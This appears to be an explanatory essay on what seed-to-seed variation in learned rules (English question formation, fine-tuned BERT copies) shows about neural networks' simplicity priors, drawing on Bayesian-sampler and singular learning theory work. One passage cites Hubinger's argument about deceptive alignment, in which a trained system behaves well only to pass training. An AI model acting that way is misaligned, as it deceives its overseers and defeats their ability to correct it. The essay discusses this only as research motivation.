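# Seed-to-seed variation in learned rules as evidence against a sharp simplicity prior

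## Rules, random seeds and simplicity priors

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Chance affects this process at several points, and a random seed is the number that determines how those chance elements turn out, so two runs on the same examples with different seeds produce different networks. These networks often score almost the same on ordinary test data but give different answers on kinds of input that the examples did not cover. This variation bears on how strongly training favours simple solutions, because if training strongly favoured the simplest rule that fits the examples, nearly every run should end with the same rule.

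The standard example is the formation of yes-or-no questions in English, in which a speaker moves an auxiliary verb such as "does" or "can" to the front of a statement. "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?", and at least two rules produce this result. The linear rule uses only word order and fronts the first auxiliary in the sentence. The hierarchical rule uses the sentence's tree structure and fronts the auxiliary of the main clause. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) uses this sentence alongside one for which the two rules give different questions, "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." The linear rule yields the ungrammatical "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", while the hierarchical rule yields "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

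The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear sentences of the second kind yet still settle on the hierarchical rule, and he concluded that they must have an innate constraint in its favour. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018) tested this argument on neural networks in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*. They trained networks on 120,000 sentences from a small artificial fragment of English and withheld every question whose subject contained a relative clause ("who doesn't sing"), since only those questions distinguish the two rules. A separate copying task included sentences with such subjects, because without them the networks could have learned that subjects never take relative clauses.

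The questions in this training set are ambiguous training data, meaning that two or more rules give the same correct answers on them. In-distribution accuracy is a network's score on new examples from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution accuracy is its score on examples from a different source, here the withheld questions. A network that follows the linear rule perfectly scores 100% in distribution and 0% out of distribution, while one that follows the hierarchical rule perfectly scores 100% on both. Only the out-of-distribution score therefore shows which rule a network has learned, and researchers still use this test. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025), for instance, uses 10,000 sentences that fit only the hierarchical rule to reveal a network's inductive bias, meaning whatever leads it to learn one rule rather than another when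 both fit the training data.

A learned rule is the general pattern by which a trained network labels inputs, including inputs unlike its training data. The term is somewhat idealised, because researchers infer the rule from outputs that can be messy. Even the best architecture that McCoy and colleagues tested got only about 13% of the withheld questions exactly right, because networks repeated, dropped or confused words. McCoy and colleagues therefore scored only the first word of each question, which is enough to tell the two rules apart. Some networks often began with an auxiliary that did not occur in the sentence, and it would be a stretch to say that these had learned either rule.

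Question formation is a deliberately constructed case of underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with similarly good scores on held-out data from the training source. They compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations, which has many equally valid solutions. They distinguish it from a more familiar kind of failure, in which the training data favour the wrong feature. For example, one network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Those marks predicted the label, so one would expect every run to pick up the same defect. With underspecification, the defects differ from run to run, so changing only the seed is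 a simple way to detect it.

Seed-to-seed variation is also a practical problem. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) discusses it in medical imaging, where the difference between two seeds of the same model can be statistically significant. This makes it hard to interpret a comparison between single runs of two different models.

### What a random seed changes

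How much the seed determines depends on where training begins. When a network is trained from scratch, as in the question-formation experiments, the seed determines all of its random initial weights and the order of the training examples. McCoy and colleagues trained 100 networks for each combination of six architectures and two versions of the language, 1,200 in total, and Qin and colleagues ran their experiments on 50 seeds.

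Fine-tuning involves much less randomness. Researchers take a pretrained model, which has already gone through a long period of general training, usually add a new output layer, and continue training on a smaller dataset for one task. Every run starts from the same pretrained weights, so the seed typically affects only the starting weights of the new layer and the order of the examples. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in these two ways. They conjecture that repeating the pretraining as well would produce even more variation.

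Runs from scratch start at widely scattered points in the space of possible weights, so agreement among them suggests a preference built into the architecture, the data or the training method. Fine-tuned runs start from nearly the same point and might agree only for that reason. If they disagree, the small remaining differences between them must have been enough to change the outcome.

### Priors, posteriors and simplicity

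The argument about simplicity uses the Bayesian idea of a prior, here a probability distribution over functions before any data come in. For an untrained neural network, the prior probability of a function is the share of random weight settings that compute it. It can be estimated by setting all the weights at random a very large number of times and recording which function the network computes each time. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) uses this definition.

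The posterior is the distribution that remains after the data have ruled some functions out. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, use the simplest version, in which a function either fits every training example or drops out entirely. If S is the training set and f is a function that fits it, then

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S),

where P(S) is the combined prior probability of all the functions that fit. Every surviving function is divided by the same number, so the data leave the ratios between survivors exactly as they were. If the hierarchical rule had three times the prior weight of the linear rule, it still has three times the weight after any quantity of ambiguous questions. Ambiguous data are useful for this reason, since any preference between the two rules in the posterior has to come from the prior.

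Training normally uses gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that each reduce the error on the examples. Drawing random weights and discarding the failures would take far too long. Mingard and colleagues therefore compare the posterior with the probability that the training method ends at a given function. The Bayesian-sampler hypothesis is that the two roughly agree. They report a close correlation on several standard architectures and datasets, with smaller differences that depend on the training settings. The hypothesis is empirical and could fail for other networks or tasks.

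The most general definition of a function's simplicity uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that computes the function. A function that answers "yes" to every input has a very short program, while one whose answers follow no pattern needs a program about as long as the full list of its answers. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed the corresponding prior, which halves a function's weight for each additional bit in its shortest program.

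Kolmogorov complexity is an imperfect measure of simplicity because no algorithm can compute it for every function and its value depends on the choice of programming language. Musat (2026) notes in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* that one could choose a language to suit almost any notion of simplicity on a finite set of data. Ordinary networks also probably do not follow Solomonoff's prior closely. Musat proves that, for an idealised class of networks, the smallest weights that can compute a function grow in a fixed relation to its Kolmogorov complexity, but this result concerns only the best possible setting of the weights. In a preliminary investigation, he found that under common choices of prior, the full posterior over weights appears unlikely to match the one that Solomonoff's prior would give.

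Researchers therefore measure simplicity with proxies, most commonly compressed length. A network with seven binary inputs and one binary output has 128 possible input combinations, so a string of 128 zeros and ones can represent any function it computes. A Lempel-Ziv measure, based on the same idea as common file-compression programs, gives this string a low score if it consists largely of repeated patterns. Valle Pérez and colleagues also tried other proxies, including the length of the shortest logical expression for the function and the function's sensitivity to small changes in the input. The proxies correlate with each other but detect different regularities, and which one best captures the regularity in real data is an open question.

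The choice of measure affects even the unicorn example. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, describe the linear rule as "much simpler" than the hierarchical one, and it clearly is simpler as an instruction to a person. They then compared whole grammars on a related task, choosing the verb form that agrees with the subject, and found that the hierarchical grammars that fit the data were often simpler than the linear ones. A hierarchical grammar can describe a noun phrase once and reuse it wherever noun phrases occur. Any claim that a network failed to find the simplest rule therefore requires specifying whether "simplest" refers to the single instruction or to the description of the entire language.

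A network can also strongly prefer simple functions without having a sharp simplicity prior, which is one so steep that the simplest rule fitting the data takes nearly all the remaining probability. A sharp prior is a much more demanding condition than a general bias towards simplicity, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each additional bit of complexity. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) trained a small network with a strong simplicity bias from 1,000 random starting points and found that it learned many different functions. However, they counted two functions as different if they disagreed on even one test input, a far finer distinction than the one between the linear and the hierarchical rule.

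### The argument in outline

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

If training follows a sharp simplicity prior, nearly all runs on the same data with different seeds should learn the same rule.

Training runs do not always converge on one rule. The question-formation networks often varied considerably even when they shared an architecture, and the 100 BERT copies scored nearly the same in-distribution but very differently on some out-of-distribution sentences.

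Step 3: Therefore the prior is not sharp, or some other premise of the argument is false.

Step 3 needs its second half because Step 1 depends on more than the prior. Step 1 assumes that the Bayesian-sampler hypothesis is at least approximately true, so that the posterior reliably predicts where runs end. It also assumes that one of the competing rules is clearly simpler than the others by the measure the prior follows, which may not be the measure a researcher has in mind.

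Writers have drawn different conclusions from the same observations. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the BERT copies varied because training offered many solutions that were equally attractive to a learner with a weak inductive bias. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, cites the same runs in his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* as evidence that the outcome depends on the route a run takes. In the talk, he asks whether a trained system might behave well only in order to pass its training. Such a system would look the same as a sincere one during training, so Hubinger uses inductive biases to judge which is more likely. He considers both the� possibility that the outcome depends on the route and the possibility that every route leads to the simplest solution. He finds some evidence for each and leans slightly towards the second.

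At least three explanations could account for the variation, and more than one could be true. The prior may be weak, giving simpler rules only a modest advantage, so that the posterior is spread over several rules and different runs learn different ones. The rules may also be nearly equal in complexity, in which case even a steep prior would barely separate them. Finally, the variation may come from path dependence, which Vivek Hebbar and Hubinger define in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of the training process. A feature that happens to develop early can remove the pressure to learn an alternative, and the run then ends with a rule that we would not have predicted from the posterior alone.

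## What a sharp simplicity prior predicts about repeated runs

How many runs in a hundred should learn the simplest rule depends on how much more prior weight that rule has than its competitors. One formula ties a function's prior probability to its complexity. Valle Pérez and colleagues took it from earlier work on input-output maps in general and applied it to neural networks:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

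P(f) is the prior probability of the function f, and K(f) is its estimated complexity in bits, usually a compressed length. The constants a and b depend on the network, not on f. The constant a sets the steepness of the upper bound on P(f), which falls by a factor of 2^a with each extra bit of complexity. Changing b raises or lowers the bound for all functions.

The formula applies only if the procedure that turns weights into functions is simple to describe and many weight settings compute the same function. Valle Pérez and colleagues claim only that if some functions are far more probable than others, the probable ones will be simple; the formula does not prove that such an imbalance exists. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) gives a rule of thumb for how large the imbalance has to be: the ratio of the highest output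 probability to the lowest should typically exceed the number of possible outputs.

### From complexity to odds

Suppose that rules A and B both fit every training example, that A is simpler, and that both have prior probabilities close to the ceiling. Dividing one by the other removes b:

P(A) / P(B) = 2^(a(K(B) − K(A))) = 2^d

Here d is the complexity gap in bits, multiplied by a. Ambiguous training data don't change the prior odds, so the posterior odds are also 2^d to 1. If each run is an independent draw from the posterior and there are only two candidate rules, the simpler rule should appear in a fraction 2^d / (2^d + 1) of the runs.

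| d (bits) | Odds for the simpler rule | Share of runs that learn it | Chance that 100 of 100 runs learn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | effectively zero |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% | effectively zero |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 89% | less than 1 in 100,000 |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 97% | 5% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% | 91% |

Ten bits of description is barely more than one character in a plain text file. If a is close to 1 and the shortest programs for two rules differ in length by a couple of characters, nearly all runs should learn the simpler rule. Disagreement between seeds therefore looks like strong evidence against a sharp prior.

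The same calculation can be inverted to estimate the gap d from the observed runs. If a share p of the runs learn the simpler rule, then d = log₂(p / (1 − p)). If 100 runs split 50–50, the 95% confidence interval for p is about 40% to 60%, so the gap is at most about 0.6 bits in either direction. A 90–10 split gives an interval for d of roughly 2.2 to 4.3 bits.

When all 100 runs agree, the data give only a lower limit of about 5 bits on the gap, because a smaller gap would probably have produced at least one exception. A thousand unanimous runs would raise the limit to about 8.4 bits, and each further tenfold increase would add only 3.3 bits. Repeated training therefore works well for measuring gaps of a few bits, but no experiment that a laboratory could afford would distinguish a gap of 20 bits from one of 1,000 bits.

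### One split measures one gap

Since d is a product, an even split shows only that the product is small. With a = 1, the two rules would have to be within 0.6 bits of each other. With a = 0.01, they could differ by 60 bits and still divide the runs evenly. Both cases would give the same counts, although the first prior is 100 times as steep per bit.

To measure *a*, a researcher would need to check how fast the log odds grow with the complexity gap across several pairs of rules whose gaps are known and different. One pair would be enough only if its gap were known precisely, and the available proxies are too crude for that. If different seeds learn different rules on a single task, this therefore counts against a sharp prior only if there is separate reason to think the rules differ substantially in complexity.

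Unanimous runs are also harder to interpret than the table suggests, because the formula gives an upper bound on prior probability but no lower bound. For a universal computer running random programs, the coding theorem gives both, so every simple output is probable. Ordinary maps have no such guarantee. Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2019), in *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, compared two folded shapes of a short RNA molecule with the same estimated complexity, 21.4 bits. Random RNA sequences produced one shape about 560 times as often as the other, a difference of just over 9 bits, because the rarer shape needs several isolated bonds that RNA does not easily form. If these shapes were two rules that a network could learn, it would learn the more probable one in 99.8% of runs, even with no difference in complexity.

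Simple but improbable outputs are common enough that *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) treats an abundance of them as a signature of this kind of bias. Dingle and colleagues show that outputs at least Δ bits below the ceiling have a combined probability of at most about 2^(−Δ+1), so those at least 10 bits below it make up at most about 0.2% of random draws.

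That limit is much less reassuring for trained networks than for random ones. Training data rule out nearly all functions, and those that still fit may mostly be ones far below the ceiling, which random networks rarely compute. If only one random network in a million fits the data, functions 20 bits below the ceiling could in principle make up the entire posterior without violating the limit. Each case therefore needs its own evidence that both rules lie near the ceiling.

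### Counting functions

Even a strong preference for simple functions may not give them most of the total probability, because there are few of them. About 2^K functions have complexity K, so if the prior probability of each one falls as 2^(−K), every level of complexity receives roughly the same total probability. Mingard and colleagues observed that this total was nearly the same across complexity levels in a small network with ordinary initial weights.

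A slightly weaker preference for simplicity makes complex functions more likely overall. With a = 0.9, a function that is 100 bits more complex than another is 2^90 times less probable. But there are 2^100 times as many functions at its level of complexity, so together they are about 1,000 times more probable than all the functions at the simpler level. A network could therefore be far more likely to compute any given simple function than any given complex one, and still compute a complex function nearly every time.

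The number of functions that fit the training data also matters. Consider a network with seven binary inputs, trained on 64 of the 128 possible input combinations, with a prior that falls as 2^(−K). A variant that follows the simplest rule on all inputs except one needs about seven extra bits to specify the exception, so it has about 1/128 of the rule's weight. There are 64 such variants, one for each input combination not used in training, and together they have about half the rule's weight. Variants with two exceptions add about a quarter of the rule's weight, those with three about an eighth, and so on. The exact simplest function therefore gets only about half the posterior, even without any competing rule, if we ignore the few bits needed to state that exceptions exist.

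Runs should therefore produce many different functions even under a strong bias, as they did in Mingard and colleagues' small network. Experiments on learned rules avoid most of this variation by grouping functions. In the question-formation task, a network that follows the hierarchical rule but mishandles a few sentences still counts as hierarchical. The relevant odds are then between two groups of functions, and they equal 2^d if each rule has a similar population of slightly imperfect variants. If one rule has more variants, the odds shift towards it.

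### The version from singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, reaches a similar prediction without measuring description length. It starts from the volume of weight settings that fit the data. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, explains the central quantity, the learning coefficient λ, in terms of how quickly this volume shrinks. As the largest allowed error ε decreases, the volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ.

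With a single weight w and an error of w², the weights with error at most ε form an interval of length 2√ε, so the coefficient λ is 1/2. Each additional weight ordinarily adds another 1/2. But if there are two weights, a and b, and the error is a²b², the fit is perfect whenever either weight is zero, so λ stays at 1/2 instead of rising to 1. A low λ means that many changes to the weights leave the output unchanged, which is what simplicity amounts to in the theory.

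With n training examples, the data can reveal errors down to a size of about 1/n. The weights that survive near a given solution therefore occupy a share of roughly n^(−λ). Watanabe's free-energy formula makes this precise:

F = nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded remainder

F is the free energy of a region, the negative logarithm of the integral over that region of the prior density times the likelihood of the data. L is the average loss per example at the region's best weights, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. The multiplicity m is a finer property of the region's geometry. All logarithms are natural. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework*, applies the formula to separate regions of weights and notes that each region's posterior probability is proportional to e^(−F).

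If one region implements rule A and another implements rule B, and both fit equally well, the terms in L cancel. To leading order the odds are

n^(λ(B) − λ(A)) to 1.

With 100,000 examples, a difference of 1 in the learning coefficient λ gives odds of 100,000 to 1, or about 17 bits. A difference of 0.1 gives only about 3 to 1. If only the leading term mattered, an even split in 100 runs would mean that the two coefficients differ by less than about 0.04. That would be a very small difference for a network with a million weights, where λ could in principle be as large as 500,000.

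In the calculation based on functions, the odds stay at 2^d however many ambiguous examples are added, while in Watanabe's they grow with the number of examples, n. They differ because the first calculation treats a function as either fitting the data or failing to, while the second assigns graded probabilities to answers. In the second, more data therefore shrink the acceptable region around each solution, and the region with the larger coefficient shrinks faster. Training on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 ambiguous examples and comparing how the runs split between rules would help show which calculation is closer to the truth, provided each run trains equally thoroughly.

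The leading term can mislead when the coefficients are close. If the multiplicities of two regions differ by 1, the odds change by a factor of log n. For 100,000 examples that factor is about 11.5, which would turn an even split into roughly 92–8. Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, use the formula to compare programs that solve the same problem, and expect the smaller terms to play a significant role there. The formula describes what happens as n grows without limit, and Watanabe says that even a huge dataset is far from infinite for a deep network.

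For simplicity to decide between two rules, they must also fit the data almost equally well. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes how a region with a higher coefficient but a lower loss eventually takes over as the data accumulate. Suppose that, on some example, networks following rule A give the correct answer a probability of only 1%, while networks following rule B give it nearly 100%. That example multiplies the odds in favour of B by about 100, so three such examples would outweigh a 100,000 to 1 advantage for A. Real datasets are rarely perfectly ambiguous between two rules, so a few stray examples could decide an outcome that a researcher attributes to simplicity.

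### Premises of the calculation

Applying these odds to an actual set of runs requires four assumptions: one rule is simpler by the network's own measure, the runs sample the posterior, training has converged, and the rules are discrete. Each can fail on its own, and most have a possible check.

A rule is simple by the network's own measure if the network's prior makes it probable. A researcher can check this directly in a very small network by sampling random weights, but not in larger networks, because almost no random network fits a substantial training set. Levine describes a method for estimating the learning coefficient by sampling weights, and a researcher could apply it around networks that learned each rule. However, the estimates would have to resolve differences of a few hundredths to explain an even split. Murfet and Troiani also show that two programs computing the same function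 can have different geometry, so a rule might have a different learning coefficient for each way of implementing it.

The premise that runs sample the posterior is the least secure, and path dependence is the obvious way it could fail. Valle Pérez and colleagues informally assume that gradient descent samples the weights with zero training error close to uniformly. In *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith and Le (2017) suggest why something like this might hold. Training usually estimates each step from a small batch of examples, and they propose that the resulting noise drives the weights out of narrow regions and towards broad ones, which have more posterior probability. In a small network trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, they found an optimal batch size that grew in proportion to the learning rate across two orders of magnitude,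 as their theory predicted. This result supports a role for noise, but it does not show that runs end in each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

Levine calls the link between Watanabe's theory and gradient descent a central open question. One of his open problems shows how little anyone can predict even in a clean mathematical setting. Networks that learn the multiplication table of a group, an algebraic structure, build their solutions from a subset of standard components, and the subset varies with the seed. The problem is to find the probability of each subset, given the network's width and the strength of the penalty on large weights. A more practical way to test whether training affects the split among learned rules is to change the batch size or learning rate while keeping the architecture and the distribution of initial weights fixed. The prior stays the same, so if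 the split changes by more than chance would explain, the training procedure must be contributing to it.

The same premise also assumes that the runs are independent. Fine-tuned copies of BERT all start from the same pretrained model, so at best they sample the outcomes available from that model. The interval of 0.6 bits around an even split would then describe only that model, and fine-tuning a second pretrained model might produce either rule much more often than the other.

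Convergence matters because the posterior contains only functions that fit the data, while a run that stops early may not have settled on a rule. Even a run with zero training error may not have converged. Mingard and colleagues recorded each function when the network first labelled every training example correctly, but the loss is usually still above zero then, and further training keeps changing the weights. If the split between rules at that point differs from the split after ten times as many steps, neither can be taken to represent the posterior without further argument. Measuring the split at several stages of training would show whether it changes.

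Finally, the formula for two rules assumes that every network follows one of them. If all the networks applied the hierarchical rule to about half of the withheld questions, a cutoff at 50% would divide them into two groups of similar size, and the formula would give a tie between two rules that no network had learned. The spread of out-of-distribution scores shows whether this has happened, because networks that learned either rule should score near 0% or 100%. There may also be more than two possible rules. If the simplest rule has ten alternatives, each 3 bits more complex, it is 8 times as likely as any one of them but is still learned in only 44% of runs.

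## Direct measurements of how strongly networks favour simple functions

Researchers can measure the prior of a very small network by brute force. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each and one binary output. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through an activation function, here the ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. Seven binary inputs allow 2^128 functions, about 3 × 10^38, and this network can express almost all of them. The researchers sampled up to 10 billion random settings of the weights and ranked the resulting functions by how often they appeared.

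The r-th most frequent function appeared with a probability close to 1 / (r ln N), where N is the number of possible functions. This formula, a version of Zipf's law, fitted the data without adjustable constants. If it holds at every rank, the most and least probable functions differ by about 39 orders of magnitude, although only about eight can be measured directly from 10 billion draws. All the frequent functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, and the curve of probability against rank barely changed when the random weights came from a different distribution.

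The formula also implies that the probability is spread thinly across many functions. The most common function would make up about 1.1% of draws, the top thousand together about 8%, and the top 10 billion about 27%.

Nobody can repeat this count for a large network on all its possible inputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues instead looked at the labels that a four-layer image network with random weights gave to 1,000 photographs from CIFAR10, a standard image dataset. They measured complexity by the critical sample ratio, the share of inputs whose label flips under a small change. Probability and complexity again correlated closely, with simpler labellings more probable.

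### Comparing trained networks with the posterior

These measurements concern untrained networks. The Bayesian-sampler hypothesis connects them to trained networks, and the main evidence for it comes from Mingard and colleagues. In their central experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They used 10,000 images from the MNIST dataset for training and another 100 for testing.

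Mingard and colleagues defined a function as the list of labels that a network gives to the 100 test images. There are 2^100 such lists, or about 10^30, and a network this large could in principle produce any of them while labelling every training image correctly. To find out which lists training produces, they trained the network a million times from fresh random weights. They stopped each run after the first full pass through the data with no training errors, and counted how often each list appeared.

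Sampling random weights could not give the posterior at this scale, so Mingard and colleagues approximated it. As the hidden layers of a random network become wider, its outputs on any set of inputs approach a joint normal distribution, and the limiting model is a Gaussian process. Standard formulas then provide the distribution of the outputs on the test images, given that the outputs on the training images are close to the correct labels. The researchers drew a million sets of test outputs from this distribution, labelled each output "even" or "odd" by its sign, and counted the lists as before.

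Each list's frequency in training was typically within a factor of ten of its frequency in the posterior. The same few tens of lists, out of about 10^30, accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. The 913 lists found in both samples made up 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the posterior draws. The average test error was 1.88% for the trained networks and 1.61% for the posterior.

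Mingard and colleagues also estimated the posterior probability of lists made by randomly flipping some labels in the correct list, using 20 random lists for each number of errors. Probability fell roughly exponentially as the errors increased. Lists with more errors also had a higher critical sample ratio, a measure of complexity, so the posterior favoured lists that were both accurate and simple. The absolute values are less reliable than the trend, since the estimates added up to about 0.1 instead of 1.

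Errors on different test images were roughly independent, so the probability of a whole list of predictions was close to the product of the separate probabilities for the 100 images. If trained networks and posterior samples got the same few images wrong at similar rates, that would explain most of the impressively close match between training and posterior.

Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for networks that classified clothing images, film reviews and measurements of the ionosphere, and for several variants of gradient descent. With one variant, Adagrad, they also continued training for 64 more passes through the data after reaching zero training error, and the correlation with the posterior was about as strong. This partly answers the worry that stopping at zero error means measuring networks before they have settled, at least for labels on ordinary test images.

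### How close the agreement is

A factor of ten, though tiny on a scale of 30 orders of magnitude, is large in an experiment that counts how many seeds learn each of two rules. If the posterior gave both rules equal weight and training favoured one by a factor of ten, about 91 runs in 100 would learn that rule. The observed gap would be 3.3 bits, even though the prior contributed none of it. The MNIST result could therefore hold as reported and the split between two rules could still be largely unpredictable.

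Training settings can affect test error independently of the prior. With Adam, a variant of gradient descent, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the average test error from 1.13% to 2.67%. Making each step four times as large at the bigger batch size reduced the error to 2.14%. The prior was the same in all three cases. When Mingard and colleagues trained with squared error instead of the more usual cross-entropy, larger batches gave better results.

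Two methods can also have nearly the same test error while favouring different functions. The neural tangent kernel approximates gradient descent with extremely small steps in an infinitely wide network. Its average error on the MNIST task was 1.69%, between those of the posterior and ordinary training. However, the lists it produced accounted for only 65.8% of the probability under ordinary training, and it put an unusually large share of its own probability on a single list with two errors.

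Mingard and colleagues attribute the general agreement to the sizes of the regions in weight space that compute each function. If one function's region is many orders of magnitude larger than another's, gradient descent is more likely to reach the larger region, whatever the details of the search. They expect this reasoning to work only when the size differences outweigh everything else that affects training.

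They tested this by giving 20% of the training images random labels, which makes the posterior much less concentrated. Training then matched the posterior much less closely. The functions that both methods found still covered 99.3% of the posterior but only 24.3% of the training runs, so training often ended at functions with little posterior weight. The average test error was 13.4% after training, compared with 5.8% for the posterior.

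This result is important for seed-to-seed variation, although random labels weaken the bias artificially and two competing rules on clean data may behave differently. If two rules have similar posterior probabilities, the size of their regions has little effect on which one gradient descent finds, and smaller influences can determine the outcome. The evidence for the Bayesian-sampler hypothesis is therefore strongest when a small group of functions has most of the posterior probability, and weakest when rules are nearly tied, as an even split between seeds would suggest.

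### Weakening the bias on purpose

A correlation between simplicity and probability doesn't show that the preference for simplicity is what makes networks generalise, because some other property of the network could be responsible. The earlier experiments could not rule this out because they had no way of changing the bias substantially. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found a way to do so in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, first released in 2023 with its title phrased as a question.

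They returned to functions of seven binary inputs, this time using a ten-layer network with a tanh activation function, which is a smooth S-shaped curve. Widening the spread of such a network's random weights makes its output much more sensitive to small changes in the input, and complex functions become more common. They could therefore weaken the simplicity bias by increasing the standard deviation of the initial weights from 1 to 8. The same change has almost no effect on a ReLU network.

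At the narrow setting, prior probability roughly halved with each additional unit of estimated complexity, a steepness of about a = 1. The bias was weaker at the wide setting, but the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. Even so, random networks at that setting mostly computed complex functions.

Both networks then learned target functions of varying complexity from 64 of the 128 inputs and were tested on the other 64. The network with the stronger bias made far fewer errors on simple targets, but both did poorly on very complex ones. The two networks differed only in the spread of their initial weights, so this is good evidence that the bias itself affects generalisation, although wider initial weights may also change how training proceeds.

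The 1,000 runs described earlier, which learned many different functions despite a strong bias, come from this experiment. The most common result in the strongly biased network was usually simpler than the target, whereas the weakly biased network typically learned functions more complex than the target. Runs varied at both settings, so a researcher could not have told from their disagreement alone which network had the stronger bias towards simplicity.

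To see how much of this the prior could explain, Mingard and colleagues predicted the outcome of training without using information about gradient descent. A function that gives the wrong label on a share ε of all inputs fits m randomly chosen training examples with a probability of about (1 − ε)^m. With 64 examples, a function that is wrong on one of the 128 inputs fits them all about 60% of the time, while one that is wrong on ten does so about 0.5% of the time. For each level of complexity, they calculated this probability for the most accurate functions they had found and multiplied it by the prior probability of that level. The resulting distribution of complexities closely resembled the one from 1,000 trained networks, for different targets and for both settings of the initial weights.

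The prediction concerns the complexity of the learned functions, so it could be right even if training chose among equally complex functions differently from the posterior. Mingard and colleagues also limit their explanation to the first-order question of generalisation, which is why networks that could memorise random labels generalise at all. They accept that training may matter for the second-order question of how to improve a network that already generalises reasonably well, for example by tuning its architecture or batch size.

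Seed-to-seed variation in learned rules does not fit neatly under either heading. Two networks with equal test scores have both generalised, and neither does better on the test data. In size, the choice between them looks more like a second-order effect, because a tenfold preference is enough to decide between two good functions, whereas picking a few good functions out of 10^30 takes a preference of many orders of magnitude.

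Mingard and colleagues could weaken the networks' usual preference for simplicity but could not increase it significantly, so they could not observe repeated runs under a much steeper prior.

### How architecture sets the preferred complexity

The contrast between tanh and ReLU suggests that a preference for simplicity depends on how a network is built. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) examined this in networks with random weights. They fed each network a regular grid of points, which for a network with two inputs produced a greyscale picture. They then measured the complexity of the output in several ways, including its compressed length and the average frequency of the waves needed to reproduce it. This average is higher for pictures with many abrupt changes than for smooth ones.

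Almost every random ReLU network produced a simple picture, regardless of its depth or the size of its weights. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activation functions, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. Residual connections, which let a signal bypass a layer, pushed all the networks towards simplicity. Multiplying internal signals together, as the attention layers of language models do, pushed them towards complexity. The number of units per layer made no difference.

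Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. It produced pictures that looked like random noise. Gradient descent could fit it to training data, but it was practically useless on new data. They used it to interpret an experiment by Chiang and colleagues, who replaced gradient descent with a random search for weights that fit the training data. The search found networks that generalised about as often as those from gradient descent. Teney and colleagues report that this result holds with a different measure of training error, but fails for their network without a frequency preference. The architecture therefore has to make simple functions common among the weights that fit the data, because fitting alone does not ensure generalisation.

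The same effects appear in the architecture behind current language models. Teney and colleagues generated 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens, or word pieces, from untrained copies of GPT-2, each with new random weights. The sequences were more compressible than random text, and replacing the activation function changed their complexity considerably. The experiment measured text from untrained models, so it is only indirect evidence about the rules a trained model uses to classify sentences.

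*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, by Teney, Jiang and colleagues, later examined which preference suits which task by learning the activation function from data. They represented the function as a chain of about 50 straight segments and adjusted its shape to improve accuracy on held-out examples, training a new network from random weights after each adjustment. For image classification, a search that started from the ReLU ended at a slightly smoother version of it, with little gain in accuracy. A search that started from a flat line ended at a wave-like curve that looked completely different and worked about as well. Equal accuracy therefore does not imply that two architectures favour the same functions.

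But the learned activation functions were clearly better than the ReLU when the same images were used for a regression task, in which the network had to output the digit as a number instead of choosing among ten categories. The resulting networks also computed more complex functions. Across 16 tabular datasets, learned activation functions closed the usual gap between neural networks and decision trees. Teney and colleagues conclude that the ReLU's bias is close to ideal for image classification but too strong for some other tasks. They caution that complexity is only one aspect of an architecture's bias, since networks of equal complexity sometimes differed in accuracy.

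### Measuring a choice between rules

Nearly all of these experiments tested networks on inputs from the same source as the training data. The 100 test images in the MNIST study came from the same collection as the training images, and the test inputs in the Boolean experiments were the ones not chosen for training. The measured probabilities therefore describe how networks differ on a few difficult but ordinary cases. They do not directly estimate the relative odds of, for example, a linear and a hierarchical rule, which differ only on kinds of input absent from the training data.

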